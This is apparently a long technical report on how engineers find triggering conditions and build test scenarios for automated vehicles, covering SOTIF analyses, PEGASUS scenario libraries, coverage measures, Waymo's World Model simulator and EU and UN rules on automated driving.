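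Many of the conditions behind the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were already on this list, including floods, temporary keep-out zones, people directing traffic and slow responses from an operator. These conditions were foreseeable, but engineers can't tell from a list how a particular system will fail in them. An entry for school buses would have prompted Waymo's engineers to test whether a car stops for one, but they would also have needed to test whether it stays stopped when another rule requires it to clear the way.

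Koopman and Fratrik argue that developers must either handle or exclude every combination of factors from the four parts of their list, which they call "almost certainly incomplete". They warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because a large fleet encounters unlikely situations often. Waymo's cars were driving roughly two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in ten million miles comes up every five weeks on average.

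### The highway chauffeur: from a function to its hazards

A US government study, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), shows how engineers can derive triggering events from a system's design. It applied the 2019 ISO document to a generic "highway chauffeur", a level 3 system that drives by itself on divided highways at up to about 130 km/h while a driver stays ready to take over on request. The system has cameras, radar, satellite positioning and maps. The study covered keeping to the middle of the lane and changing lanes, and it relied on analysis, without simulation or road tests.

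The analysts first described the function and the parts that perform it, then applied systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of giving the right commands at the right time. The chauffeur has three relevant commands: adjust the car's position in the lane, change lanes, and ask the driver to take over. For each command, the analysts listed the circumstances that affect its safety. For a lane change, these are the space in the target lane (four states) and the space ahead in the current lane (two states).

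They then applied six guidewords to each combination, to cover problems such as a command that comes too late. This gives 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 cases for a lane change and 150 for all three commands. After also examining the driver's actions, they arrived at four hazards:

- H1: the car leaves its lane or the road while the system is engaged.
- H2: it changes into a space that something else occupies.
- H3: it does not complete a lane change and ends up between lanes.
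- H4: the system interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency braking.

Next, the analysts combined each hazard with types of road. They kept every combination that could injure someone and people could not easily control. They assumed that a level 3 driver would not intervene in time, since the driver may be looking elsewhere.

### From a hazard to its triggering events

Becker and colleagues searched for triggering events by asking what could exceed the known limits of each sensor and algorithm. They also went through a list of 210 features of roads, weather and traffic and asked which could lead to an unsafe command.

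The table follows one chain through the study.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Keep the car centred between the lane markings |
| Unsafe command | Steer away from the centre of the lane |
| Hazard H1 | The car leaves its lane or the road |
| Hazardous event | It leaves its lane on a multi-lane road and may sideswipe another car |
| Safety goal SG-1 | Prevent lane departures during lane centring |
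| Element with the weakness | The lane model algorithm, which works out lane boundaries from camera data |
| Triggering event LM-7 | The algorithm takes skid marks, traces of old markings or other features for lane lines |
| Countermeasure MM-43 | Distinguish lane lines from tyre marks, shadows and other marks on the road |

The analysts found 59 triggering events that involve limits of the system. Of these, 20 concern the sensors and maps, 35 the algorithms and 4 the system as a whole. Another 22 involve the driver, such as a driver waking up confused when the system hands back control. The analysts also proposed 126 countermeasures.

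Under the 2022 definitions, LM-7 includes both a triggering event, the skid marks, and a wrong output, mistaking them for lane lines. Many of the 59 entries describe only a wrong output, such as the system misjudging the curve of the road. Engineers still have to work out which roads would cause that.

MM-43 is also closer to a requirement than a solution, because it states what the algorithm must achieve but not how. The study doesn't set most of the numerical limits, since they depend on the actual system.

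The list of 210 features drew partly on a US database of fatal crashes, which helped the analysts find a less obvious problem. When lane markings disappear, the chauffeur may follow the vehicle ahead. The database records many drivers who swerve or drift out of their lane, and the chauffeur could copy them. The proposed countermeasure is to compare the leading vehicle's path with landmarks beside the road.

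Crash records are less useful for finding conditions that confuse only machines, such as the reflective strips that kept some cars from braking.

*Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a companion paper by Rau, Becker and Brewer, shows why features also need to be considered together. When snow covers the lane markings, the system should use guardrails to find its lane. But heavy snow may also stick to the radar and keep it from detecting the guardrails. The main method and its backup then fail for the same reason, and the car may drift into the next lane.

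Analysts must also decide how specifically to describe each triggering event. "Markings with low contrast" is easy to list but hard to test, while a more specific list would have to include raised markers, short lines in roadworks, a change from asphalt to concrete and many other cases. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance on this in the 2019 document.

A feature can also be on the list without the analysis covering its significance. The study's features include cones and traffic officers, but its tables for the camera treat them only as secondary factors that could make a scenario more challenging. The tables do not cover whether the system would understand that a row of cones closes a lane. This omission may be reasonable for a chauffeur system that hands difficult stretches back to its driver, but a robotaxi has no driver to take over.

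### When the system doesn't notice the problem

Becker and colleagues also suggest a way to judge whether a known triggering event is acceptable:

F ≥ P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄]

P₁ is the probability of meeting a triggering event that requires the driver to take over, and P₂ is the probability that the system fails to notice the problem and gives no alert. P₃ is the probability that the driver fails to prevent harm without an alert, and P₄ is the probability that the driver fails to prevent it with one. F is the highest acceptable value.

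If, for illustration, P₂ is 0.5, P₃ is 0.8 and P₄ is 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.425. If better self-monitoring reduces P₂ to 0.1, the expression falls to 0.125, and the risk drops by about 70% even though the car meets the triggering event just as often. A system that follows skid marks with high confidence is therefore more dangerous than one that detects it has lost the lane. The study notes that data for the four probabilities are not readily available and that the probabilities may not be independent.

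### How long an error must last, and how strong a condition must be

STPA finds dangerous commands but doesn't show how large an error has to be before it matters. *STEAM & MoSAFE* addresses this by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour. Engineers first determine which deviations, such as an interruption in braking, would cause a collision in a given scenario. They then use a model of the system to derive the most general pattern of errors in each module that would produce such a deviation. Finally, they look for conditions that could cause that pattern.

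In a simple example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its detector can register the vehicle from 80 metres away. The car brakes at 6 metres per second squared whenever the detector registers the vehicle, and otherwise keeps its speed. Braking to a stop takes 33 metres, which leaves 47 metres, or 2.3 seconds at the initial speed. Missed detections that total less than 2.3 seconds cannot cause a collision, whenever they occur, because the car covers less distance during a miss once it has slowed down. The engineers can therefore ignore a brief flash of glare and concentrate on conditions that could hide the vehicle for longer, such as low sun or an unusual trailer.

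This method needs accurate models of the system and the road. It identifies a pattern of errors but not its cause, so a person still has to think of possible causes, such as an unusual trailer.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* also limits possible triggering events to conditions that affect the system's inputs. An obstacle's colour can qualify because it changes the camera image. Road friction does not change the image, so it counts only as a condition that can turn bad behaviour into harm.

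In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues at Virtual Vehicle, a research centre in Graz, Austria, count a slippery road as a triggering event because it weakens braking. They analysed a test robot that has four lidars and brakes for obstacles. For each type of weather in a database, they asked whether it could affect sensing, data interpretation, decision-making or braking. Heavy snow could shorten the lidar's range, fog could look like an obstacle, and heavy rain could lengthen the stopping distance.

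The robot drives at 50 km/h and takes up to one second to respond. It calculates the distance at which it must brake by assuming that it can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared and might still be speeding up during the response time. With the paper's values, this distance is about 40 metres. If a wet road reduces braking to 80% of normal and the robot approaches at a constant speed, it needs 38 metres to stop and just avoids the obstacle. Below about 73%, it hits the obstacle, so rain is a triggering event for this robot only when it makes the road that slippery.

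*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023), a second Virtual Vehicle paper, describes how to find such thresholds automatically. It defines each condition by limits on measurable quantities. Heavy snow, for example, means visibility of no more than 500 metres, and a more detailed version also multiplies road friction by 0.8. When two conditions limit the same quantity, the tool applies the stricter limit, so snow at night has the light level of night. The tool then runs the tests with and without the condition and compares the results, such as the time left before a collision. If performance falls outside the acceptable range, the potential triggering condition is confirmed.

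The paper describes the tool's design but reports no test results. The approach is better suited to weather, which engineers can describe in metres and lux, than to an officer's gesture or a costume. It also tests only conditions that someone has already added to the database.

### Bosch's search for conditions nobody listed

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern tried to find conditions that were missing from the experts' list. They compared what the experts knew with a lidar system's actual errors and looked for scenes where the two didn't match.

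A Bayesian network represented the experts' knowledge. In this type of diagram, arrows connect causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities. The network had seven variables. Weather affects the road surface and the lighting, and both affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something blocks the object) and truncation (part of the object is outside the field of view) affect whether the lidar misses the object.

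The data came from a car with four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected objects, driven mostly on European motorways. The paper mentions about 20,000 data instances, but its breakdown by setting lists 199,645 points from motorways and 863 from urban roads. People had labelled the objects that were present. Adee and colleagues considered objects within 140 metres ahead of or behind the car and 50 metres to either side, and counted an object as missed if no detection matched its label.

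The researchers filled in the probability tables by counting cases in a random 80% of the data, and used the remaining 20% for testing. For example, if the system missed 40 of 100 heavily occluded objects with no reflection or truncation, the table gives a 40% probability of a miss under those conditions.

### The p-value step with small numbers

For each test object, the method looks up how probable the outcome was according to the network. It then calculates a p-value, the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable. Because many objects have exactly the same probability, the p-value is a range:

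p_min = L / (M + 1)

p_max = (L + E + 1) / (M + 1)

M is the number of training objects, L is the number with a less probable outcome, and E is the number with an equally probable one. The object scores 1 if the whole range lies below 0.05 and 0 if the whole range lies above it. If the range includes 0.05, the score is the fraction of the range below 0.05.

Suppose there are 999 training objects and occlusion is the only known cause of misses. The lidar system misses 6 of the 600 visible objects and 160 of the 399 occluded ones.

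| Test object | Probability in the table | p-value range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but missed | 1% | 0 to 0.007 | 1 |
| Occluded and missed | 40% | 0.006 to 0.167 | 0.27 |
| Occluded but detected | 60% | 0.166 to 0.406 | 0 |
| Visible and detected | 99% | 0.405 to 1 | 0 |

The method flags a scene if its total score exceeds 5% of the number of objects in it. For a scene with 20 objects, the limit is 1. Two missed objects that were occluded score 0.55 together, and the scene passes because occlusion explains the misses well enough. Two missed objects in plain view score 2, so the experts inspect the scene.

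Suppose they notice that the traffic was dense and add traffic density to the network. If the training data had 12 visible objects in dense traffic, including all 6 that the system missed, the new table gives a 50% probability of a miss there. With the other rates unchanged, the two misses now score 0 and the scene no longer stands out. A fall in the number of flagged scenes is the evidence that the new condition belongs in the network.

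### What the lidar scenes revealed

On average, the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to inspect. Adee and colleagues chose the run with the most scenes flagged for missed objects, and the experts could suggest a new condition for 33 of these 62 scenes. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, the vehicle's activity (such as parked or moving) 11 times, and cars on a trailer 5 times. They also found labelling errors in 8 cases, which are faults in the data rather than the lidar system.

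The table shows how the number of flagged scenes changed when the researchers altered the network.

| Change to the network | Flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
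| Motorway or urban road affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The retests were useful because they ruled out plausible ideas. Vehicle activity had seemed relevant in 11 cases, but adding it made the network fit worse. Most engineers would expect the accepted condition, dense traffic, to make a lidar system miss more objects, and a good checklist would include it. The cars on a trailer were a more unusual find, but the researchers couldn't test them because the data had no label for them.

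The statistics don't establish the cause either. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that traffic density may be a proxy for another factor, such as a type of vehicle common in heavy traffic. They also found and tested the condition in the same recordings, so testing it on new ones would provide stronger evidence.

The method counts a missed object only if the labels include it, so it does not count an object that the people labeling the data also overlooked. It also assumes that rare scenes appear in the test data but not in the training data, which a random split cannot guarantee. The network in this study covered only missed objects, so it would not flag a car that detects every cone and then drives between them.

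### Mining fleet logs

Companies with many cars on the road can't label everything they record. A hundred cars that each drive eight hours a day and record ten frames a second produce 28.8 million frames daily. Companies can instead search the logs for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a safety driver taking over, or an object that the lidar detects and the camera doesn't. If two sensors disagree in only 0.1% of frames, that leaves 28,800 frames a day to inspect. Engineers can narrow these down by requiring that a disagreement last for a second or concern something in the car's path.

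Log mining can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. Uber's safety drivers routinely met jaywalkers, so the company's logs may well have contained pedestrians whom the software kept reclassifying. Searching for such cases might have exposed the weakness before the crash in Tempe. Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first school bus event that the company traced to its faulty release.

A search of recorded driving data can find only events that have already happened to some car and left a trace that the search covers. If two sensors agree but are both wrong, a search for disagreement between them misses the error. A car that enters a closed lane between cones may drive so smoothly that a search for hard braking finds nothing. To find this error, the search would need an independent record of the closure, such as one from the road authority.

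Industry experts told Becker and colleagues that they combine recorded driving with analysis. For instance, a road test may reveal a new mixture of weather and road conditions, and engineers add a known difficulty, such as a car cutting in. This gives them a new scenario without a car having to encounter it first.

### Searching and proposing with AI models

Engineers can also search recordings by giving a vision-language model a written description, such as "firefighter in the road". This can find events that the car did not visibly react to, although the models tested on SearchAD did poorly on rare objects.

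Language models can also propose conditions themselves, drafting a long checklist in minutes and combining entries that an expert might not think to put together. Since they learn largely from text, they are likely to be better at suggesting events that people have written about, such as parades and floods, than at predicting which clothing will cause errors in a particular camera system. Engineers therefore have to test the suggestions on the driving system itself.

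*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes an automated search for triggering events. AI agents generate layouts as structured text, and the Unity 3D engine runs the navigation software in them. If the software violates a safety limit, the framework flags the layout as an unknown hazardous scenario and links it to a triggering condition, such as a blocked view, clutter or a narrow passage. Engineers can then use the layout's text file to repeat the failure exactly.

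A failure in a generated layout may only confirm what the engineers already knew, such as that narrow passages cause trouble. The framework also describes each scene as symbols on a grid instead of rendering it in full detail. It is suited to finding difficult arrangements of objects, but it can't reveal problems that depend on appearance, such as a costume, glare or skid marks that look like lane lines.

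## Scenario libraries and simulators, and what they leave out

Once engineers have thought of a possible triggering event, they have to test how the system responds. Staging a flood or a motorway pile-up on a test track is slow and sometimes dangerous, so they do much of this work in simulation. They can simulate a child entering the road ten thousand times, at a slightly different speed each time, without endangering anyone.

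Simulators need scenarios to run. Germany's PEGASUS project developed a scenario library that describes each situation by a fixed set of quantities. Waymo has built a generative model that can produce a scene from a written request.

### The PEGASUS project and its three levels of scenario

PEGASUS ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with a budget of €34.5 million and 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Volkswagen and Bosch. Like the US government study of lane centring, it used a level 3 highway chauffeur as its example.

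Steininger (2019) explained on behalf of the project, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, that test drives alone could not show that such a system was safe. Human drivers covered 614 million kilometres of motorway per fatal accident. The project calculated that test cars would have to drive 6.14 billion kilometres to show with 95% confidence that the system halves this risk. Human drivers would have ten fatal accidents over that distance on average, and a system with half their risk would have five.

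PEGASUS therefore chose to vary the driving situations deliberately, using three levels of description. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) define these levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range.

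In one PEGASUS example, the functional scenario is a car approaching a slow-moving traffic jam in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, on a curve, in summer rain. The table shows six of the ten quantities that describe this scenario at the other two levels.

| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 2 to 4 m | 3 m |
| Curve radius | 600 to 900 m | 700 m |
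| Speed of the traffic jam | 0 to 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Car's starting distance | 50 to 300 m | 200 m |
| Car's speed | 80 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Rainfall | 0.1 to 10 mm/h | 2 mm/h |

The levels are useful because experts discuss hazards in words, while a simulator needs numbers. A logical scenario can also include the probability of each value and conditions that link the quantities, such as requiring an overtaking vehicle to be faster than the one it overtakes. But continuous ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, and even ten values for each of the ten quantities would give ten billion.

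A scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds pass and fail criteria, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). The choice of criteria matters as much as the choice of scenario. With "no collision" as the only criterion, Waymo's cars would have passed in all 11 closed-lane events that the company counted in autumn 2026.

### Six layers for describing a scene

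PEGASUS also sorted the contents of a scene into layers so engineers could go through them one at a time. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended the model from motorways to cities.

| Layer | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and permanent traffic guidance | Lanes, road markings, traffic lights |
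| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, guardrails, street lamps |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, a fallen tree on the street |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, a tree as it falls |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain, wind, lighting, ice on the road |
| 6 | Digital information | State of the traffic lights, mobile network coverage |

An engineer who works through these layers is less likely to forget roadworks or a loss of network coverage. In this model, the San Francisco power cut changed layer 6 at many junctions at once, because the traffic lights were still there but their state had changed. The layers also make tests easier to simplify. A test of a planner may need only the roads, the signs and the moving objects, while a test of perception also needs the buildings and the weather.

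Scholtes and colleagues limit the model to what is physically observable and exclude goals, values and expected behaviour, so that the same description can serve any driving system. Layer 4 can therefore describe a police officer standing in a junction with a raised arm, but not the requirement that a car stay where it is until the officer signals again. Engineers have to add that requirement to the pass and fail criteria, which they can do only if they have thought of it.

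### What a trillion combinations leave out

Suppose a library describes city driving by 20 factors with four values each, such as dry, wet, snowy and icy for the road surface. This gives 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Simulating them all would take 1,000 computers about 35 years if each ran one combination per second.

Engineers can reduce the work by testing every pair of values at least once instead. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 3,040 pairs of values. A single test covers 190 of them, one for each pair of factors, so at least 16 tests are necessary. In practice, a few dozen are enough.

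This saves a lot of work if most failures depend on one or two factors, but it is more likely to miss failures that depend on three. Any three factors have 64 combinations of values, and 40 tests can cover at most 40 of them.

Neither the trillion combinations nor the few dozen tests cover a factor that is missing from the list. Suppose the engineers leave out whether someone is directing traffic, so every test takes place at a junction where nobody is. They later add this as a 21st factor, with the values "nobody", "police officer", "road worker" and "bystander". The table shows how this changes the coverage of the old tests.

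| Measure | With 20 factors | With 21 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations covered, if all 1.1 trillion were run | 100% | 25% |
| Pairs of values covered by the few dozen tests | 100% | 93% |
| Tests with a police officer directing traffic | 0 | 0 |

The pair measure stays high because the old tests still cover all 3,040 original pairs and 80 of the 320 new ones. A report of 93% coverage would look reassuring even though no test included an officer.

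A factor can also be missing because it did not exist when the engineers wrote the list. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of e-scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared on the streets, though not necessarily rare.

The limits of a parameter range can also hide a weakness. The PEGASUS example has curve radii from 600 to 900 metres. On a 600-metre curve, the narrow radar described at the beginning of this report reaches about 105 metres along the lane, which is enough for a car at 100 km/h to slow down for one at 30 km/h. It fails at those speeds on a 300-metre curve, which is outside the range. The tests would still have revealed the radar's weakness, because the example's other ranges include a car approaching a stationary traffic jam at 130 km/h. That car needs 217 metres to stop at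 a moderate deceleration of 3 metres per second squared.

Menzel and colleagues note that combining values systematically does not by itself meaningfully measure test coverage. A more recent standard, ISO 34505, addresses this problem with criteria such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) dates the standard to June 2025. These criteria help engineers choose among the scenarios they have, but a coverage figure still depends on which scenarios are on the list.

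### Public scenario databases

Sharing a library could shorten the list of missing factors, because an event that one company has encountered may be unknown to another. According to ASAM (2021), which maintains both formats, PEGASUS promoted OpenSCENARIO as a common format for describing events and OpenDRIVE as one for describing roads. Two successor projects, with 20 and 23 partners, extended the work to level 4 and 5 driving in cities. They ended in 2022 and 2023.

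Several countries have built their own scenario databases, including StreetWise, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, and France's ADScene. In 2019 the United Kingdom presented its catalogue, MUSICC, to the UN forum for vehicle regulations and suggested that regulators might need a database independent of industry. The UN working group on validation agreed that a catalogue might be necessary, but it had no time to create one and expected that maintaining one would be difficult. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports both the proposal, in *Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for CAVs (MUSICC)* (2019), and the working group's response.

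Shared scenario databases are hard to maintain because roads and driving systems both change. They also cannot contain every condition that exposes a weakness in a particular system. The priority rule that made Waymo's cars drive off from stopped school buses might have no equivalent in a competitor's software. Another company could still benefit from the general scenario, in which a car must stay stopped for a bus while something else prompts it to move.

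### Steering a simulator towards failure

A program can search for failures instead of spreading tests evenly over the parameter ranges. Engineers define a score, such as the smallest gap between the car and any other object during a run, and the program uses the results so far to choose new values likely to lower it. PEGASUS used simulation this way to look for safety violations and find the borders of the regions where they occur.

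The radar example shows how much a search reduces the number of runs. At 100 and 30 km/h, the car fails on a 300-metre curve and passes on a 1,000-metre one. The program tests the midpoint, 650 metres, where the car passes, so the border must lie between 300 and 650 metres. It then tests 475 metres and keeps halving the range. After five runs, it has narrowed the border to between 344 and 366 metres. Testing every whole metre would take about 700 runs.

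This works because the car fails below a certain radius and passes above it. Other weaknesses have no such pattern. In the IIHS tests, the Mazda braked harder on an unlit road for a reflective jacket than for black clothes, but it did not brake at all for reflective strips. A search for weaker braking would have moved away from reflective clothing and missed the strips.

The score can also miss the failure, as can a search of driving logs for hard braking. A car in an empty closed lane keeps a good distance from everything, so the engineers would need a separate score for entering closed lanes.

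Searches also tend to find absurd scenes, such as a pedestrian appearing one metre in front of a fast car, because no system could handle them. Engineers can exclude them by limiting what counts as plausible, but limits that are too strict may also exclude real events, such as jet fighters crossing the road at some naval air stations.

### Replaying a recorded drive with changes

Recorded drives give engineers realistic scenes to start from. PEGASUS planned test drives by route, weather and time of day, but did not link them directly to its library of logical scenarios. Steininger's diagram of the method labels unexpected results from the drives "surprises" and shows a tool, Replay2Sim, that brings the recordings into the simulator. Such recordings could add scenarios to the library, but only for events a car had already encountered.

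A replay of recorded sensor data is most reliable while the car behaves as it did in the recording. When Uber ran the data from the Tempe crash through its revised software, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact. After that, the recorded data no longer matched what the sensors would have registered. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared is 3 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 12 metres behind after two.

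To continue the test, the simulator has to generate the view from the new position. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, uses recorded images to rebuild a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. It breaks down if the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never recorded some of the surfaces that should now be visible (Waymo, 2026).

Simulations also have to account for how other road users might react. Elaine Herzberg might have stopped or hurried if she had noticed the car slowing down. Volvo's simulation of the crash varied her walk to allow for some of this uncertainty, but it assumed ideal sensors, so it could not test whether the car's perception system would have detected her.

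### Waymo's World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates the whole scene. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will continue, including how it changes in response to an action. Waymo's description suggests that its model works in the following steps.

1. Google DeepMind trained a general world model, Genie 3, on a very large and varied collection of videos.
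2. Waymo trained it further, so that it produces lidar data matching the company's own sensors as well as camera images.
3. An engineer sets up a scene with a written request, a layout of roads and road users, or a recorded drive.
4. The driving system receives the generated sensor data and decides how to steer and brake.
5. The model generates the next moment of the scene from that decision, and the last two steps repeat.

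Waymo does not explain how it trained the model to produce lidar data. Its cars record camera and lidar data at the same time, so the model could have learned from those recordings which lidar points correspond to which parts of an image.

The model can also replay a recorded drive along a different route and convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would have collected in the same place. Waymo considers the converted videos the most realistic because they start from real footage.

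According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, which limits them to what its cars have encountered. This is a strong argument for starting with general video, because a fleet may never have recorded a tornado or an elephant on the road, while other people have often filmed both. Waymo's published examples include these two, as well as a car-sized tumbleweed, a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a *T. rex*.

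Waymo's fleet had already encountered the last of these. In 2019, the company published camera video of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes. This makes the generated dinosaur a useful test of the model, because engineers could compare how the driving system responds to it and to the recorded ones.

A generative model can add details that nobody requested, so it may produce combinations that are missing from a structured library. But this also makes coverage harder to measure. A PEGASUS engineer can list the curve radii tested, but nobody specified in advance all the details a generated street would contain. Someone also still has to request unusual objects, such as an elephant. A language model can write these requests, but then the range of events depends on what that model generates.

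### Can recorded data supply the right physics?

The test determines how accurate a generated event has to be. If an elephant is standing in the road, the system has to detect a large obstacle and stop, so it hardly matters whether the elephant's ears move correctly. If the elephant charges, the result depends on how fast it runs and turns. The videos may show the elephant running and turning, but they don't come with measurements of speed or force.

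Floods are harder to simulate because a video shows the surface of the water but seldom its depth. The same picture could show water 10 or 60 centimetres deep, and the depth determines whether a car gets through, stalls or floats away. Water can also reflect a laser beam away from the sensor, so a real lidar may receive few points from a flooded street. General video contains no information about this effect, so the model has to extrapolate from whatever wet roads Waymo's cars have recorded.

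Two months after Waymo announced the model, one of its cars drove into a flooded street in San Antonio. Waymo has not said whether it had tested such a scene, so the incident does not show that the simulator was wrong. Because the weakness concerned higher-speed roads, a car could have handled the flooded cul-de-sac perfectly and still failed in San Antonio. To find the weakness in simulation, engineers would have needed to combine a flood with a faster road and count slowing without stopping as a failure.

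People's behaviour may be the hardest part to generate. Most recorded traffic shows human drivers responding to one another, but someone waving and shouting to warn a driver about a flood may do something different on noticing that nobody is at the wheel. Waymo has recorded many encounters between people and driverless cars, but few can have taken place during a tornado or a fire.

### How to check a simulator against the road

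Waymo reports that its system drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, but its announcement gives no measure of how well behaviour in the World Model matches behaviour on the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The example scenes are convincing, but a scene that convinces a person may still differ from a real one in ways that affect learned perception.

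Schmidt and colleagues found that their novelty detector recognised real bad weather far more reliably than artificial fog, although different cameras and locations may explain part of the gap.

Researchers could check a simulator directly by staging the same scene on a track and in simulation, then comparing the distance at which the system detects an object and the moment it brakes. The IIHS results would make a demanding test, because a good simulation of the Mazda would have to reproduce its failure to brake for a mannequin wearing reflective strips. A simulator with ideal sensors would show the car detecting the mannequin every time.

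The number of comparisons limits what such a check can establish. If the simulator and track results agree in all 30 independent pairs of runs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. This result would also apply only to conditions like those on the track. Testers cannot stage a tornado, so confidence in a simulated one has to come from similar cases, such as strong wind and flying debris.

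Simulated failures are easier to verify than simulated successes. Engineers can often reproduce a failure on a track or find the error in the software, and if the simulator was wrong, they have lost some time. When a car wrongly passes a simulated test, nothing prompts them to investigate.

### When a detector's error does not become a vehicle's failure

A test of the detector alone can also exaggerate a problem. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether false detections of a stop sign would make a self-driving car stop. The tests used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with simulated pedestrians in printed clothing designed to confuse the detector. This is a deliberate version of the case Koopman asked about, a student with a stop sign on their T-shirt.

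With one pedestrian, the clothing made the perception model more likely to detect a stop sign, but the car did not make a full stop in any of 10 runs. It also did not stop when two pedestrians stood still. When two pedestrians moved along with the car, so that the error persisted, the car stopped in up to 50% of runs.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that an error has to last before it affects the vehicle. This fits the earlier example of a car that could briefly fail to detect a stationary vehicle without hitting it. Engineers testing only the detector would have counted the single pedestrian as a failure, although the rest of the system kept the car moving.

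The result comes from one driving program in clear midday weather, and ten runs without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 26%. The detector's weakness also remained, and it caused a failure once the error lasted longer. Testing the detector helps find such weaknesses, and testing the whole system shows which ones matter in a given scene.

### What European rules require

The European Union has allowed the approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022, but generally only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

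The regulation lists test scenarios for these cars. In one, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just after a downward ramp. The manufacturer selects the scenarios relevant to the operational design domain. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios.

A fixed list suits a slow car in a car park better than a robotaxi in a city, but the car park tests still have a gap. They use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking feature can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, so a car could stop for it in all eight locations and still miss a smaller child. The regulation separately requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path, so the authority would have grounds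 to ask for a test with a smaller object.

A French study for the transport ministry, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, looks for gaps in the scenario lists of the EU's broader regulation on automated driving. It proposes filling them by combining factors, and identifies high speed with a blocked view as an especially critical combination. This method can find missing combinations, but only of factors that someone has already listed.

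### The UN's global rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads and set criteria for judging whether virtual test tools are credible.

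One part of the package, UN Regulation 185, was still a draft in early December. According to the official United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026. If too few object, it will take effect in early 2027.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells scenario-testing software, quotes the main requirements. Manufacturers must describe how they identify scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random methods. They must also explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD stands for operational design domain. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of the virtual, track and road tests.

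The passages that Foretellix quotes set no common target. A manufacturer could propose the pair measure from the earlier example and report 100% coverage of a list that omits police officers. An assessor who noticed the omission would have a reason to reject that claim, because the rule calls for coverage of foreseeable conditions and an officer directing traffic is foreseeable.

The regulation classifies situations as nominal, critical or failure. A failure situation involves a fault, such as a broken sensor, and a critical one requires prompt action to avoid or mitigate a crash. An empty closed lane is neither, so it would probably count as nominal. Manufacturers who look for difficult tests mainly among the critical and failure situations could easily miss it.

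An amendment proposed on 10 June would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For a generative model, this could mean stating in which kinds of weather the company has compared generated lidar data with real recordings. Under a separate European Commission proposal, any virtual tests that assessors use to check a manufacturer's results should stay within the capability of the tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

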